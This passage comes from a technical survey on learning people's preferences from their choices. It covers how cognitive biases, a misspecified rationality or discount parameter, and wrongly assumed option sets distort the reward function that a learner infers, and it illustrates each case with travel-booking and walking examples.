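In the 2001 experiment, these corrections removed the discrepancies between answers to the two kinds of question that Hershey and Schoemaker had compared. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend using corrected utilities whenever an analyst cannot work through the biases with the person.

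In a harder test, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2005) asked 65 economics students in Murcia to value two states of ill health by five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. Under expected utility, the five methods should agree. One of the states involved moderate pain and some trouble with walking and washing. Its median utility was 0.68 when students compared 24 years in this state with a gamble between full health and death, but 0.49 when they compared a 35 percent chance of the state with some chance of full health. Correcting with the 1992 estimates changes these figures to 0.40 and 0.70, so the gap grows and changes direction.

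The corrections worked better when the researchers fitted the weighting curves and λ to the students' own answers. Across both health states and three durations, 15 of the 60 comparisons between methods still showed a significant difference, compared with 33 using the 1992 estimates and 44 under expected utility. The students seem to have overweighted small probabilities less than Tversky and Kahneman's curve implies.

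It is also possible that prospect theory describes the wrong bias. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility performed well when no option was close to certain, but failed near certainty for about 40 percent of their subjects. Their results strongly rejected prospect theory's probability weighting. The simplest explanation, in their view, was that people like certainty for its own sake. In one version of this idea, certainty multiplies an outcome's utility by a fixed factor, and several of the estimates from the Murcia data put this factor at about 1.56. The traveller's single answer of 0.90 therefore has at least five interpretations:

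| What the learner assumes about her | Dublin's utility |
|---|---|
| She maximises expected utility | 0.90 |
| She minds losses 2.25 times as much as gains | 0.80 |
| She weights probabilities by the 1992 curve | 0.71 |
| She does both | 0.65 |
| Certainty multiplies utility by 1.56 | 0.58 |

Whether the learner should remove a liking for certainty at all is a separate question, since she may endorse it on reflection.

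If the learner can choose its questions, it can try to avoid the bias without identifying it. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, proposed comparing lotteries only with other lotteries. The assistant would ask what chance of Cardiff is as good as a 35 percent chance of Dublin, with Amsterdam as the alternative in both cases. If she answers 25 percent, Dublin's utility is 0.25/0.35, or 0.71. In Murcia, the two methods of this type gave similar results under expected utility, although they could share an error that comparing them would not reveal. An assistant with only a booking record cannot use this approach, because the site chose the options.

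### Temptation

Biases also affect choices between earlier and later rewards. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward delayed by d days keeps a fraction of its value such as 1/(1 + d), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. In the first case she compares 100 with 110/2 = 55, and in the second 100/31 = 3.2 with 110/32 = 3.4. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. No constant daily discount factor fits both choices, because the first requires a factor below about 0.91 and the second requires one above it.

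Her next choice depends on whether she foresees this change. A naive discounter expects to stick to her present plan, while a sophisticated one correctly predicts that she will be tempted. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two women looking for somewhere to eat. In a simplified version with numbers we have added, doughnuts are worth 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 18. The nearest doughnut shop is 5 minutes away. The café is 8 minutes away by a road that passes a second doughnut shop after 6 minutes, or 9 minutes away by a quieter road.

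Alice is naive. From home, the café is worth 18/9 = 2.0 to her and the nearest doughnuts 10/6 = 1.7, so she sets out for the café by the shorter road. When she is one minute from the second shop, its doughnuts are worth 10/2 = 5 and the café, still three minutes away, is worth 18/4 = 4.5, so she goes in and eats doughnuts. Beth is sophisticated and knows she would do the same on that road. She takes the longer, quiet road because the café is still worth 18/10 = 1.8 that way, more than the nearest doughnuts.

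A learner that assumes optimal planning with random error cannot explain either walk well. If Alice wanted doughnuts, she should have gone to the nearer shop, and Beth had no reason to take a detour. A learner that records only where Alice ends up will infer that she prefers doughnuts, with more confidence every day. Evans and colleagues make the same point about a person who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model might predict this person's behaviour accurately but be wrong about what they value.

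Evans and colleagues' learner considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting, naivety and random error, and weights each by how well it explains the observed walk. From Alice's walk, it infers that either her choices are very random or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than doughnuts, but not by much. With our numbers, the café must be worth more than 15 for her to set out towards it and less than 20 for her to give in to the doughnuts.

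Evans and colleagues checked whether such inferences are reasonable by asking people to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café before. They rated giving in to temptation the most plausible explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation the most plausible explanation of Beth's. In another, participants without this background wrote their own explanations, which were mostly false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as liking the second doughnut shop better. The learner also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation fits the walks only within a narrow range of utilities.

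In the last experiment, participants saw a walker who ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the detour. The learner put the probability that this walker preferred the café at 59 percent, and 54 percent of the 50 participants thought so too. A learner that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred the opposite and treated the detour as random error. So many people do not equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one, although the participants were almost evenly split. The walker was also fictional, so nobody could check whether they were right.

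### False beliefs and missed details

Suppose the traveller values a sunny trip to Dublin at 1 and a wet one at 0. She thinks the chance of sun is 20 percent, when it is really 60 percent. She will give up Dublin for any trip with a guaranteed value above 0.2. A learner that assumes she knows the true odds will divide 0.2 by 0.6 and conclude that she values a sunny trip at only 0.33. The methods that Rawat and Rust survey infer preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Choices depend on both beliefs and utilities, so the learner has to know one to work out the other.

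In the doughnut example, Beth's detour may not reflect a bias if the quiet road also leads to a noodle shop that has closed. She may have set out for noodles, not knowing that the shop had closed, and settled for the café. The learner that Evans and colleagues built allows for this possibility. If Beth probably believed that the noodle shop was open, her walk suggests that she likes noodles, but if she knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence either way.

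People can also overlook things they would care about if they noticed them, like the baggage fees in our example. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) studies this in a simple driving game. The driver earns 100 points for reaching a goal, and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Driving on ice carries no direct penalty, but the car slips sideways with probability 0.4. The simulated driver plans with a simplified picture of the road that contains only the objects worth attending to, and may also have a habit of ignoring certain objects. A driver who ignores ice will cross it as if it were dry road.

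A standard learner might infer that this driver enjoys ice. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether any such reward could explain the behaviour. They gave the learner the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and a further bonus for ice between cones, allow for random error, and change the discount factor. It still could not reproduce the driving. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, whereas the learner's best imitation mostly crossed only one, behaved more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. A poor fit like this can reveal that the learner's behavioural model is wrong. In the standard gamble there is no poor fit to notice, because a false utility of 0.90 fits the answers exactly.

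With the right model of attention, Banerjee and colleagues could estimate the habits. They simulated 1,000 drivers and recovered their tendencies to ignore ice or cones fairly accurately. The tendency to ignore parked cars was harder to recover, because crashing is so bad that drivers pay attention to parked cars whatever their habits. In a more realistic simulator built on recorded traffic scenes, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate each simulated driver's habits. These tests used no human drivers and assumed that the learner already knew the rewards. They show that a learner can infer biases when it knows the values, but not that it can infer both at once.

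### Teachers who are still learning

A teacher who is new to a choice may not yet know what she likes. Someone who has just joined a film service, for example, might try several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a teacher's choices, which depends on how she learns.

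The teacher's choices may be noisily rational, based on estimates of her own tastes that approach the truth over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a simple method works in this case. The learner counts how often the teacher has chosen each option and applies the logit formula to the frequencies, as if she had always known her tastes. Suppose she picks at random for her first 100 bookings and then takes the beach hotel 73 percent of the time. With k = 1, the true utility gap is 0.99. The learner estimates 0.47 after 200 bookings, 0.88 after 1,000 and 0.98 after 10,000. The error shrinks because her early choices make up an ever smaller share of the record.

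The other possibility, which assumes less about the teacher, is that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average value she loses by not always taking the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as she does by assuming that her latest choice is the best one. In the simplest setting, the observer's total loss is at most hers plus 1. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much better the best option is, because a teacher who ends up taking that option every time reveals no more than a perfectly rational one.

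Both results depend on the teacher eventually learning what she likes. *Preference Discovery* presents a theory and an experiment on people who learn their tastes by experience, and concludes that they may never learn some of them. Trying something new means giving up a familiar alternative, and people are less likely to do so if they are impatient, cautious or poor, or if the new item is rare, expensive or unappealing at first sight. Their choices eventually stabilize, but not necessarily on what they would like best. For example, a traveller who wrongly assumes that she would hate sleeper trains will never book one, so the assistant cannot learn from her bookings that she would love them.

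### When the correction is wrong

Modelling the wrong bias can be worse than modelling none. Suppose Dublin's utility is 0.71, as before, but the traveller is an optimist about standby tickets and treats a 60 percent chance as 71 percent. She is then indifferent at 0.60. A learner that assumes expected utility records 0.60, which is 0.11 too low. A learner that applies the prospect theory correction with the 1992 estimates gets 0.35, which is 0.36 too low, because the correction is meant for a pessimist.

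A learner can also mistake a genuine preference for a weakness. A man who thinks the second shop makes better doughnuts will walk past the turning for the first and go into the second, as Alice did. An assistant that assumes he is a naive discounter will infer that he wanted the café and start sending him there.

Assuming that people have no biases can be just as harmful. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated teachers with known biases and measured how much probability a learner gave to their true reward functions. When the learner treated a systematically biased teacher as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she does not look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The learner assumes she has considered both and concludes that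 the larger reward cannot be much better.

The correction does not have to be exact to be useful. In many of the simulations, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A learner that used the wrong formula for short-sightedness also did better. These learners corrected in the right direction, unlike the one that assumed an optimistic teacher was pessimistic.

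Another approach is to assume as little as possible about the bias. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require only an upper limit on how much value each teacher loses through her mistakes. The learner then keeps every reward function under which no teacher exceeds her limit. Suppose it knows that the traveller never loses more than 0.20 in utility when she chooses between Dublin and the ticket. She prefers Dublin to any ticket with p below 0.90, so Dublin's utility is at least 0.70. Her other choices do not lower the upper end of the range, so the learner keeps all values from 0.70 to 1, including the true value of 0.71. If it had wrongly set the limit at 0.10, the range would have started at 0.80 and excluded the true value.

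This caution makes the answer less precise, but other teachers with different weaknesses can narrow the range. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which their method comes arbitrarily close to the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, while two standard methods, one based on maximum entropy and the other on rankings of the teachers, retain a fixed error. Methods that maximise likelihood tend to assign high rewards to whatever teachers do often, including their shared mistakes.

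### Why a known bias can help

A biased teacher can be more informative than a perfectly rational one if the learner knows the bias exactly. As we have seen, random error can reveal the strength of a preference, and Chan and colleagues prove an extreme case. If one action is worth 0 and the other an unknown positive whole number, a rational teacher always picks the second, so its policy contains no information about the number. A noisily rational teacher's policy is different for each number, which lets the learner identify it exactly.

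Systematic biases can help for the same reason, even without randomness. In the doughnut example, a perfectly patient woman goes to the café whenever it is worth more than the doughnuts, so her arrival shows only that it is worth more than 10. Alice goes to the nearest doughnut shop if the café is worth less than 15, ends up at the second shop if it is worth between 15 and 20, and reaches the café if it is worth more than 20. If the learner initially thinks all values from 0 to 30 are equally likely, the patient woman's choice provides 0.92 bits of information on average, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Alice's choice provides 1.46 bits because her behaviour, though worse for her, varies more with what she values.

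Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. The driver must merge between two slower cars, and the learner must infer which of four weights the driver places on keeping up speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight, so the learner assigns a probability of about 25 percent to the true weight, no better than guessing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges if speed matters little but leaves the road to overtake if it matters a lot, so the learner assigns about 50 percent to the true weight, on a logarithmic average.

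They also tested eight departures from rational planning in small random environments, including optimism, an exaggerated sense of control and hyperbolic discounting. Seven of these, at some strength, gave the learner more information than rational behaviour did. The exception was their version of prospect theory's treatment of gains and losses. Many other settings made inference harder, especially extreme ones. For example, if a person is so short-sighted that she never considers the café, the learner can't infer from her choices how much she likes it.

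All the teachers in these experiments were simulated because researchers cannot assign biases to real people and have no independent record of people's true rewards to compare with the learner's estimates. Chan and colleagues suggest that it might be useful to train people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. The robot would then know which bias to expect, but it would still need a precise model of that bias to learn more than it could from a rational teacher.

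## How large an error in the utility function follows from a small error about the teacher

In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, a roughly correct model of a teacher's bias often worked much better than assuming noisy rationality. No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that under certain conditions a small error in the behavioural model leads to only a small error in the learned reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard behavioural models, an arbitrarily small error can lead to a reward function far from the true one. The two results are compatible because they allow the learner different sets of reward functions and measure its error in different ways.

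More data does not remove errors of this kind. The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines robustness for a learner with unlimited data. A behavioural model is robust to a particular mistake about the teacher if the learner still learns a reward function equivalent to the teacher's.

### Measuring the error in the model

Suppose the beach hotel is worth 1 more to the traveller than the station hotel, and k is 1. The assistant's model predicts that she will choose the beach hotel 73.1 percent of the time. But she chooses it 76 percent of the time, because the site shows it with better photographs. The model does not account for the photographs, so the assistant infers a utility gap of ln(0.76/0.24), or 1.15.

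Hong and colleagues measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each choice, divide the probability that the teacher really makes it by the probability that the model gives it, and take the logarithm. The divergence D is the average of these logarithms over her choices:

D = 0.76·ln(0.76/0.731) + 0.24·ln(0.24/0.269) ≈ 0.0022

A perfect model has a divergence of zero. For small errors, doubling the difference in probabilities roughly quadruples the divergence. When decisions are linked, Hong and colleagues either average the divergence over the situations the teacher encounters or take the worst case over all situations and rewards.

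### A small error that ruins the estimate

Hong and colleagues' negative result uses the stricter, worst-case measure and applies to any problem in which the teacher picks from a continuous range, such as how much to spend. For any assumed model and any set of observed choices, they construct a teacher who is arbitrarily close to the model and for whom every observed choice was the most likely one. Yet the squared error in the learned reward is more than half the largest possible.

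Their example has a single choice between 0 and 1, which we can think of as the share of her budget that a traveller spends. Her reward depends on a parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, and is highest when the share she spends equals θ. The learner sees her spend everything, assumes she is noisily rational, and infers that θ is close to 1. But the traveller has a bias that appears only if θ is below 0.001, meaning she wants to spend almost nothing. In that case, she is a billion times more likely than the noisily rational model predicts to pick an amount within a tiny interval around the one the learner saw. A learner that knew about the bias would conclude that θ is close to 0.

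The bias barely affects her behaviour overall. If the interval's width is a trillionth of the range, she picks an amount inside it less than once in a thousand choices, and a narrower interval brings her behaviour even closer to the model.

Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, since someone fixated on spending £1,999.37 would presumably also be drawn to £1,999.36. The bias also has to be fitted to the data after the learner has seen them. If this traveller made a thousand more choices, nearly all of them would fall outside the interval, and the learner would soon correctly infer that she prefers to spend little.

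### When small errors stay small

The positive result requires that choice probabilities change smoothly as the reward changes. Hong and colleagues assume that they are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if we plot the logarithm of the probability of any choice against the parameters, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with some fixed curvature c. They also assume that only one set of parameters fits the teacher's behaviour best. The expected squared distance between the learned and true parameters is then at most

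(2/c)·D

where D is the average divergence in the situations the teacher gets into.

The reason is fairly simple when data are plentiful. The learner picks the parameters that make the observed choices most probable under its model. Let d be the distance from these to the true parameters. Because of the curvature, the true parameters fit worse than the learner's by at least c·d²/2 per choice on average. Nothing predicts the teacher's choices better on average than her real choice probabilities, and the true parameters, put through the learner's model, fit worse than those probabilities by exactly D. The learner's parameters can therefore fit better than the true ones by at most D, so c·d²/2 is at most D.

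For the two hotels, the curvature is P·(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the beach hotel. If the utility gap is known to be between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105. When D is 0.0022, the estimated gap is off by at most 0.20, and the actual error is 0.15.

The guarantee is weaker for strong preferences because the curve flattens out. Suppose the true gap is 5, so the model predicts that the teacher will choose the beach hotel 99.3 percent of the time, and the photographs raise the actual rate to 99.8 percent. The divergence is 0.0023, almost the same as before, but the assistant now infers a gap of 6.2. Its error is 1.2, about eight times as large as before.

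Log-concavity requires, roughly, that raising a reward never makes an action less attractive and then more attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will not make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues note that ordinary problems can break this rule. In their small grid example, going up from the centre is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. A learner that observes someone going up must choose between two separate ranges, and a slight error in the model could make it choose the wrong one. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could get a disastrously wrong reward function without knowing it.

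They also apply the bound to two kinds of bias. If the teacher's discount factor differs slightly from the one the learner assumes, the divergence is at most proportional to the difference. The same holds if her beliefs about where her actions lead are slightly wrong. But the constants are too large for these bounds to be of much practical use. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the formula limits the divergence to 3.6. A model that gave each action a probability of one half when the teacher always chose the same one would have a divergence of only 0.69. The formulas still show that the error goes to zero as the mismatch does.

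### Tests with simulated and human teachers

Hong and colleagues tested whether reward errors stay small under more natural biases. In three grid mazes, a simulated teacher could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Each step had a 30 percent chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner was given everything except the value of the goal. Some teachers underestimated the chance of an unintended move and headed for the goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. In both cases the reward error rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

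The size of a bias predicted reward errors less well than its effect on the teacher's behaviour did. The same mistake about slipping caused larger reward errors in one maze than in the others, and it also changed the teacher's behaviour more in that maze.

They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how the teacher flew. Some simulated teachers misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly.

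Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people and trained a single policy to imitate all of them. These pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. A learner that assumes they are experts will therefore infer the wrong position for the pad. Hong and colleagues started with a model of a near-optimal pilot and blended in more and more of the human policy. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the model did, and small errors in the model never produced a terrible estimate.

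This evidence is encouraging but limited. The learner had to find only one number in each test. The "human" teacher was a computer policy that averaged ten people, and the model improved by moving straight towards that policy. A researcher refining a model of real people does not know which direction to move it.

### The distance between two reward functions

Hong and colleagues compare the parameters of reward functions, while Skalse and Abate compare how the functions rank policies, using the distance described earlier, which ranges from 0 to 1. To calculate it, they first remove every difference that potential shaping or redistribution could account for, then scale what is left of each function to length 1. This makes functions that rank all policies in the same order identical. The distance is half the length of the straight line between the two results, so it depends only on the angle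 between them.

For a single choice among three cities, the first step amounts to subtracting the average utility. Suppose the traveller's true utilities are 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. The table compares them with five functions that an assistant might learn:

| Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 0° | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 28° | 0.24 |
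| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 60° | 0.50 |
| 0.29 | 1 | 0 | 90° | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 180° | 1 |

At a distance of 0.71 the learned utilities are uncorrelated with the true ones, and at 1 they are exactly reversed. Skalse and Abate consider a distance of 0.5 very large. An assistant with the utilities in the third row would still get some choices right, such as Bangkok over Amsterdam. But it would give up a guaranteed trip to Cardiff for a ticket with a 30 percent chance of Bangkok and a 70 percent chance of Amsterdam. By the traveller's own utilities, the trip to Cardiff is worth 1 and the ticket has an expected utility of 0.225.

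### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate determine exactly which mistakes about the teacher leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The only such mistake is a wrong value of k in the noisily rational model, or a wrong weight on randomness in the maximum-causal-entropy model. If the learner assumes an optimal teacher, any mistake can change the ranking.

A learner that needs only the best policy, not the full ranking, can tolerate larger errors about the teacher. Whatever the exact frequencies of the teacher's choices, the noisily rational model still identifies the best policy as long as the teacher sometimes takes each action and, in every situation, takes the best actions most often. The traveller who is swayed by photographs meets this condition if she still picks the better hotel more often than not, but a short-sighted person fails it because he usually stops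 at the nearer, smaller reward.

These results concern exact recovery, but a learner that gets the ranking slightly wrong may still be useful. Skalse and Abate therefore also ask whether small errors in the model keep the distance between the learned and true reward functions small. They show that this holds only if reward functions that are far apart produce clearly different behaviour. Otherwise, a slight disturbance in the behaviour could make the learner mistake one for the other. They prove that no continuous behavioural model meets this requirement for any distance below 1. A model is continuous if small changes in the rewards cause only small changes in behaviour, as in both noisy models.

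The proof relies on teachers who are nearly indifferent between the options. Suppose the beach hotel is worth 0.02 more to the traveller than the station hotel. With k = 1, she should choose it 50.5 percent of the time. If a small bias lowers this to 49.5 percent, the assistant infers that the station hotel is worth 0.02 more. The distance between the two utility functions is then 1, the maximum, because the ranking is reversed. But the parameter that Hong and colleagues would look at has changed by only 0.04, and the traveller loses 0.02 in utility each time the assistant books the wrong hotel. Skalse and Abate measure regret relative to the range between the best and worst outcomes the teacher could get, so a complete reversal gives the maximum regret even when the outcomes differ very little in utility.

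Skalse and Abate prove that requiring rewards of a certain minimum size does not exclude such teachers, because shaping can make rewards large without making the teacher care more about her choices. For example, a woman who hates every journey into Bristol and loves every journey out has large rewards on both legs, but she may be almost indifferent between going through Bristol and going direct.

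Very strong preferences cause a similar problem. With k = 1, a traveller with utilities of 0, 10 and 20 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff picks Cardiff 99.995 percent of the time. So does one with utilities of 10, 0 and 20. The two travellers' utility functions are 0.5 apart, but a learner could hardly distinguish their behaviour.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate's results on the discount factor and the transition probabilities apply even to ordinary teachers. If the learner assumes a discount factor that differs at all from the teacher's, none of the three standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. This is true whichever discount factor we use to judge the result, as long as the teacher's actions affect what happens next. Any error in the assumed transition probabilities has the same consequence.

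The traveller's two routes to Cardiff show why. With her discount factor of 0.9, the route through Bristol is worth 2 + 0.9·4 = 5.6 to her. This is 0.6 more than the direct train, and she takes the Bristol route 65 percent of the time. The assistant knows that k is 1 but assumes a discount factor of 0.8.

If the assistant already knows the rewards for the trip to Bristol and the direct train, it only has to find the reward for the onward trip. It solves 2 + 0.8·r = 5.6 and gets 4.5 instead of 4. If it assumed a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.8, it would get 4.04. The error shrinks as the mismatch shrinks, as Hong and colleagues would predict.

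Now suppose the assistant has to infer all three rewards. It may settle on 18.4 for the trip to Bristol, −16 for the onward trip and 5 for the direct train. At its assumed discount factor of 0.8, the route through Bristol is worth 18.4 − 0.8·16 = 5.6, which fits her behaviour. At her real discount factor of 0.9, that route is worth only 4, so the learned function ranks the direct train first. The same error can occur even if the assistant assumes a discount factor of 0.89. Rewards of 148, −160 and 5 would then fit her behaviour, but the route through Bristol would again be worth only 4 at her real discount factor.

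The more accurate the discount factor, the larger the rewards needed to produce this reversal. If the assistant knew that every reward was between -10 and 10, a mismatch of 0.01 could change the gap of 0.6 by at most 0.1, too little to reverse it. Hong and colleagues assume bounded rewards and a unique best-fitting reward function. In their mazes, the learner varied only the value of the goal, and no two values of the goal differ by shaping. They set partial identifiability aside to study errors in the model separately. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, so a small error in the model can combine with the freedom to shape rewards.

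Skalse and Abate considered the objection that their results might depend on reward functions that nobody has. When the learner is wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, assumptions about the teacher's true reward function do not help by themselves, because for every true function there are very different ones that the teacher's behaviour cannot rule out. Restricting both the true function and the ones the learner may return can help, as we saw with redistribution. For example, shaping is impossible if only a single transition is rewarded. But the restriction has to be true of the teacher. An assistant that fits a few weights to well-chosen features is therefore closer to the case Hong and colleagues studied, while one that fits a large neural network with no such restriction is closer to Skalse and Abate's worst case.

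A system whose learned rewards are only slightly wrong can still behave badly in a new environment. Hong and colleagues note that some environments magnify small differences between the learned and true rewards, so they measure the error in the parameters.

### Errors in the assumed noise level

A wrong value of k is the least harmful mistake in Skalse and Abate's analysis. If the traveller's k is 1.2 and the assistant assumes 1, the assistant estimates every utility gap at 1.2 times its true size. An assistant that always takes the option with the highest estimated utility will still make the right choices.

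The scale does matter to an assistant that randomises. Villin and colleagues judge a policy by its reward plus a bonus for randomness, as in the maximum-causal-entropy model. If the learned rewards are too large, the assistant's behaviour will be too predictable by this standard. The loss grows at most with the square of the relative error in k, so an error of 20 percent may cause about four times the loss of a 10 percent error. More demonstrations do not reduce this loss.

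A wrong k is more serious when the teacher is more consistent in some choices than in others. Suppose the traveller answers direct questions about hotels carefully, with k = 2, but books flights late at night, with k = 0.5. She prefers the beach hotel to the station hotel by 1, and a morning flight to an evening flight by the same amount. She will pick the beach hotel 88 percent of the time and the morning flight 62 percent of the time. An assistant that assumes k = 1 throughout will infer gaps of 2 and 0.5. It will then accept an evening flight to get her the beach hotel, even if she loses slightly more from the change of flight than she gains from the better hotel.

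In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied learners that combine several types of feedback. A teacher could demonstrate a task, compare two attempts at it, or stop a robot partway through. Researchers often assume the same k for all of these, usually 1. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated k separately for each type by asking the teacher to respond as if she had certain known rewards. In simulations with noisily rational teachers, 20 such responses let the learner do about as well as if it had known the true k. When the teacher was very noisy, this learner did much better than one that assumed k = 1.

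They also found that overestimating k does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a learner considers it equally likely that the beach hotel is worth 1 more or 1 less than the station hotel. It is actually worth 1 more, but the traveller books the station hotel by mistake. After seeing this booking, a learner that assumes k = 1 gives the truth a probability of 27 percent, while one that assumes k = 5 gives it only 0.7 percent. Overestimating k makes the learner treat mistakes as firm evidence, while underestimating it makes the learner slow to draw conclusions. The learners in these tests had only five responses to infer the reward from, so an early mistake could have a large effect.

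Adjusting k can partly make up for a bias that the learner does not model. It helped when simulated teachers were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments of an experience, but not when they were optimistic about their chances. For optimistic teachers, the best value of k varied widely across reward functions, so an estimate made with known rewards did not carry over to unknown ones. Even where the adjustment helped, a learner with the correct model of the bias often did far better.

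When the learner can choose which type of feedback to request, a wrong k also leads it to ask the wrong questions. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a teacher who was very noisy in demonstrations (k = 0.1) but reliable in comparisons (k = 10). A learner that assumed k = 1 for every type of feedback underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons. Here, using the correct values to select questions was particularly important. In another simulation, the learner overestimated k for all types of feedback, and using the correct values to interpret the answers was more important than using them to select questions.

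Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and made comparisons through an easier interface. Estimating k improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people got nearly all right. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose between asking for demonstrations and comparisons. The method depends on people being able to act as if they wanted what they were told to want. That was easy in this study, where the task was to reach squares of a certain colour, but Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult in other settings.

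## How the process that produced the data shapes the learned utility

A traveller's booking record depends on her tastes, but also on which hotels the site showed her and in what order, and it may include other customers' bookings. Even if she has no biases, a learner that doesn't account for these factors can infer the wrong utilities, and collecting more data in the same way usually won't correct the error.

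### Options the teacher never had

To interpret a choice, a learner has to know which other options the teacher considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study learners that are wrong about which options those were. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches his eye and he never notices the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes he considered both concludes that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

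Suppose five hotels cost £100, £150, £200, £250 and £300 a night, and the traveller wants to save money. Only the two most expensive have rooms left when she searches, so she books the one at £250. The assistant starts out thinking it equally likely that each extra £50 lowers her utility by 1 or raises it by 1. With k = 1, its conclusion depends on what it thinks was available:

| Hotels the assistant thinks she could have booked | Probability it gives to the truth, that she dislikes paying more |
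|---|---|
| £250 and £300 (correct) | 73% |
| All five | 12% |
| £100, £150, £200 and £250 | 5% |

In the last row, her hotel is the most expensive on the assistant's list, so she seems to have made the worst choice for someone who wants to save money. If the same thing happens on three trips, the odds against the truth rise from 20:1 to about 8,000:1.

Freedman and colleagues measured the harm in simulations. A simulated person demonstrated a walk across a grid with a goal and patches of lava, and the learner inferred how much the person minded lava and delay. The researchers varied which walks the person could choose from and which ones the learner thought possible. They then compared the learner's performance with that of a learner that had the correct list. The table gives the average loss over 24 runs of each kind, with negative numbers for cases where the mistaken learner did slightly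 better:

| The learner's list of options | Best option open to the person | Best option not open to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | 0.04 | (impossible) |
| Too long | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | −0.001 | 2.06 |

A learner's errors about which options a person had are mild when the best option was among them, because the person picks it whatever else is available. Freedman and colleagues prove that these errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either of two lists of options and the learner is equally likely to mistake each list for the other. The loss from one mistake then equals the gain from the reverse mistake.

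The severe errors occur when the best option was unavailable to the person and the learner's list also omits options that were available. The chosen option can then be the worst on the learner's list, like the £250 hotel, and the learner infers the opposite of the person's true preferences. Even in this group, the typical run lost nothing, because the learner's beliefs did not shift enough to change its behaviour. The average is high because a few runs had large losses, the largest being 24.7.

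Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a learner should err on the side of assuming too many options rather than too few. In the hotel example, the full list does less damage than the list of four, but it still leads the assistant to the wrong conclusion. However, an assistant can clearly tell that its list is incomplete if she books a hotel that isn't on it.

The researchers mostly chose the lists at random, although people don't overlook options that way. In a more realistic test, the simulated person considered only walks that ended at the goal, as someone might after hearing the word "goal". Every such walk crossed lava. The learner assumed that the person had also considered stopping short of the lava, and this small mistake produced a loss of 0.67.

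### Options the teacher never saw

A customer may also fail to look at a hotel that is on the page. Suppose a beach hotel and a station hotel each suit 20 percent of customers. Customers look at the first search result 90 percent of the time and at the second 30 percent, and they click on any hotel they look at that suits them. If the beach hotel always comes first, 1,000 searches produce 180 clicks on it and 60 on the station hotel. A learner that treats every click as a choice between the two counts the beach hotel as chosen 75 percent of the time. The hotels are equally good, but with k = 1 the learner infers a utility gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

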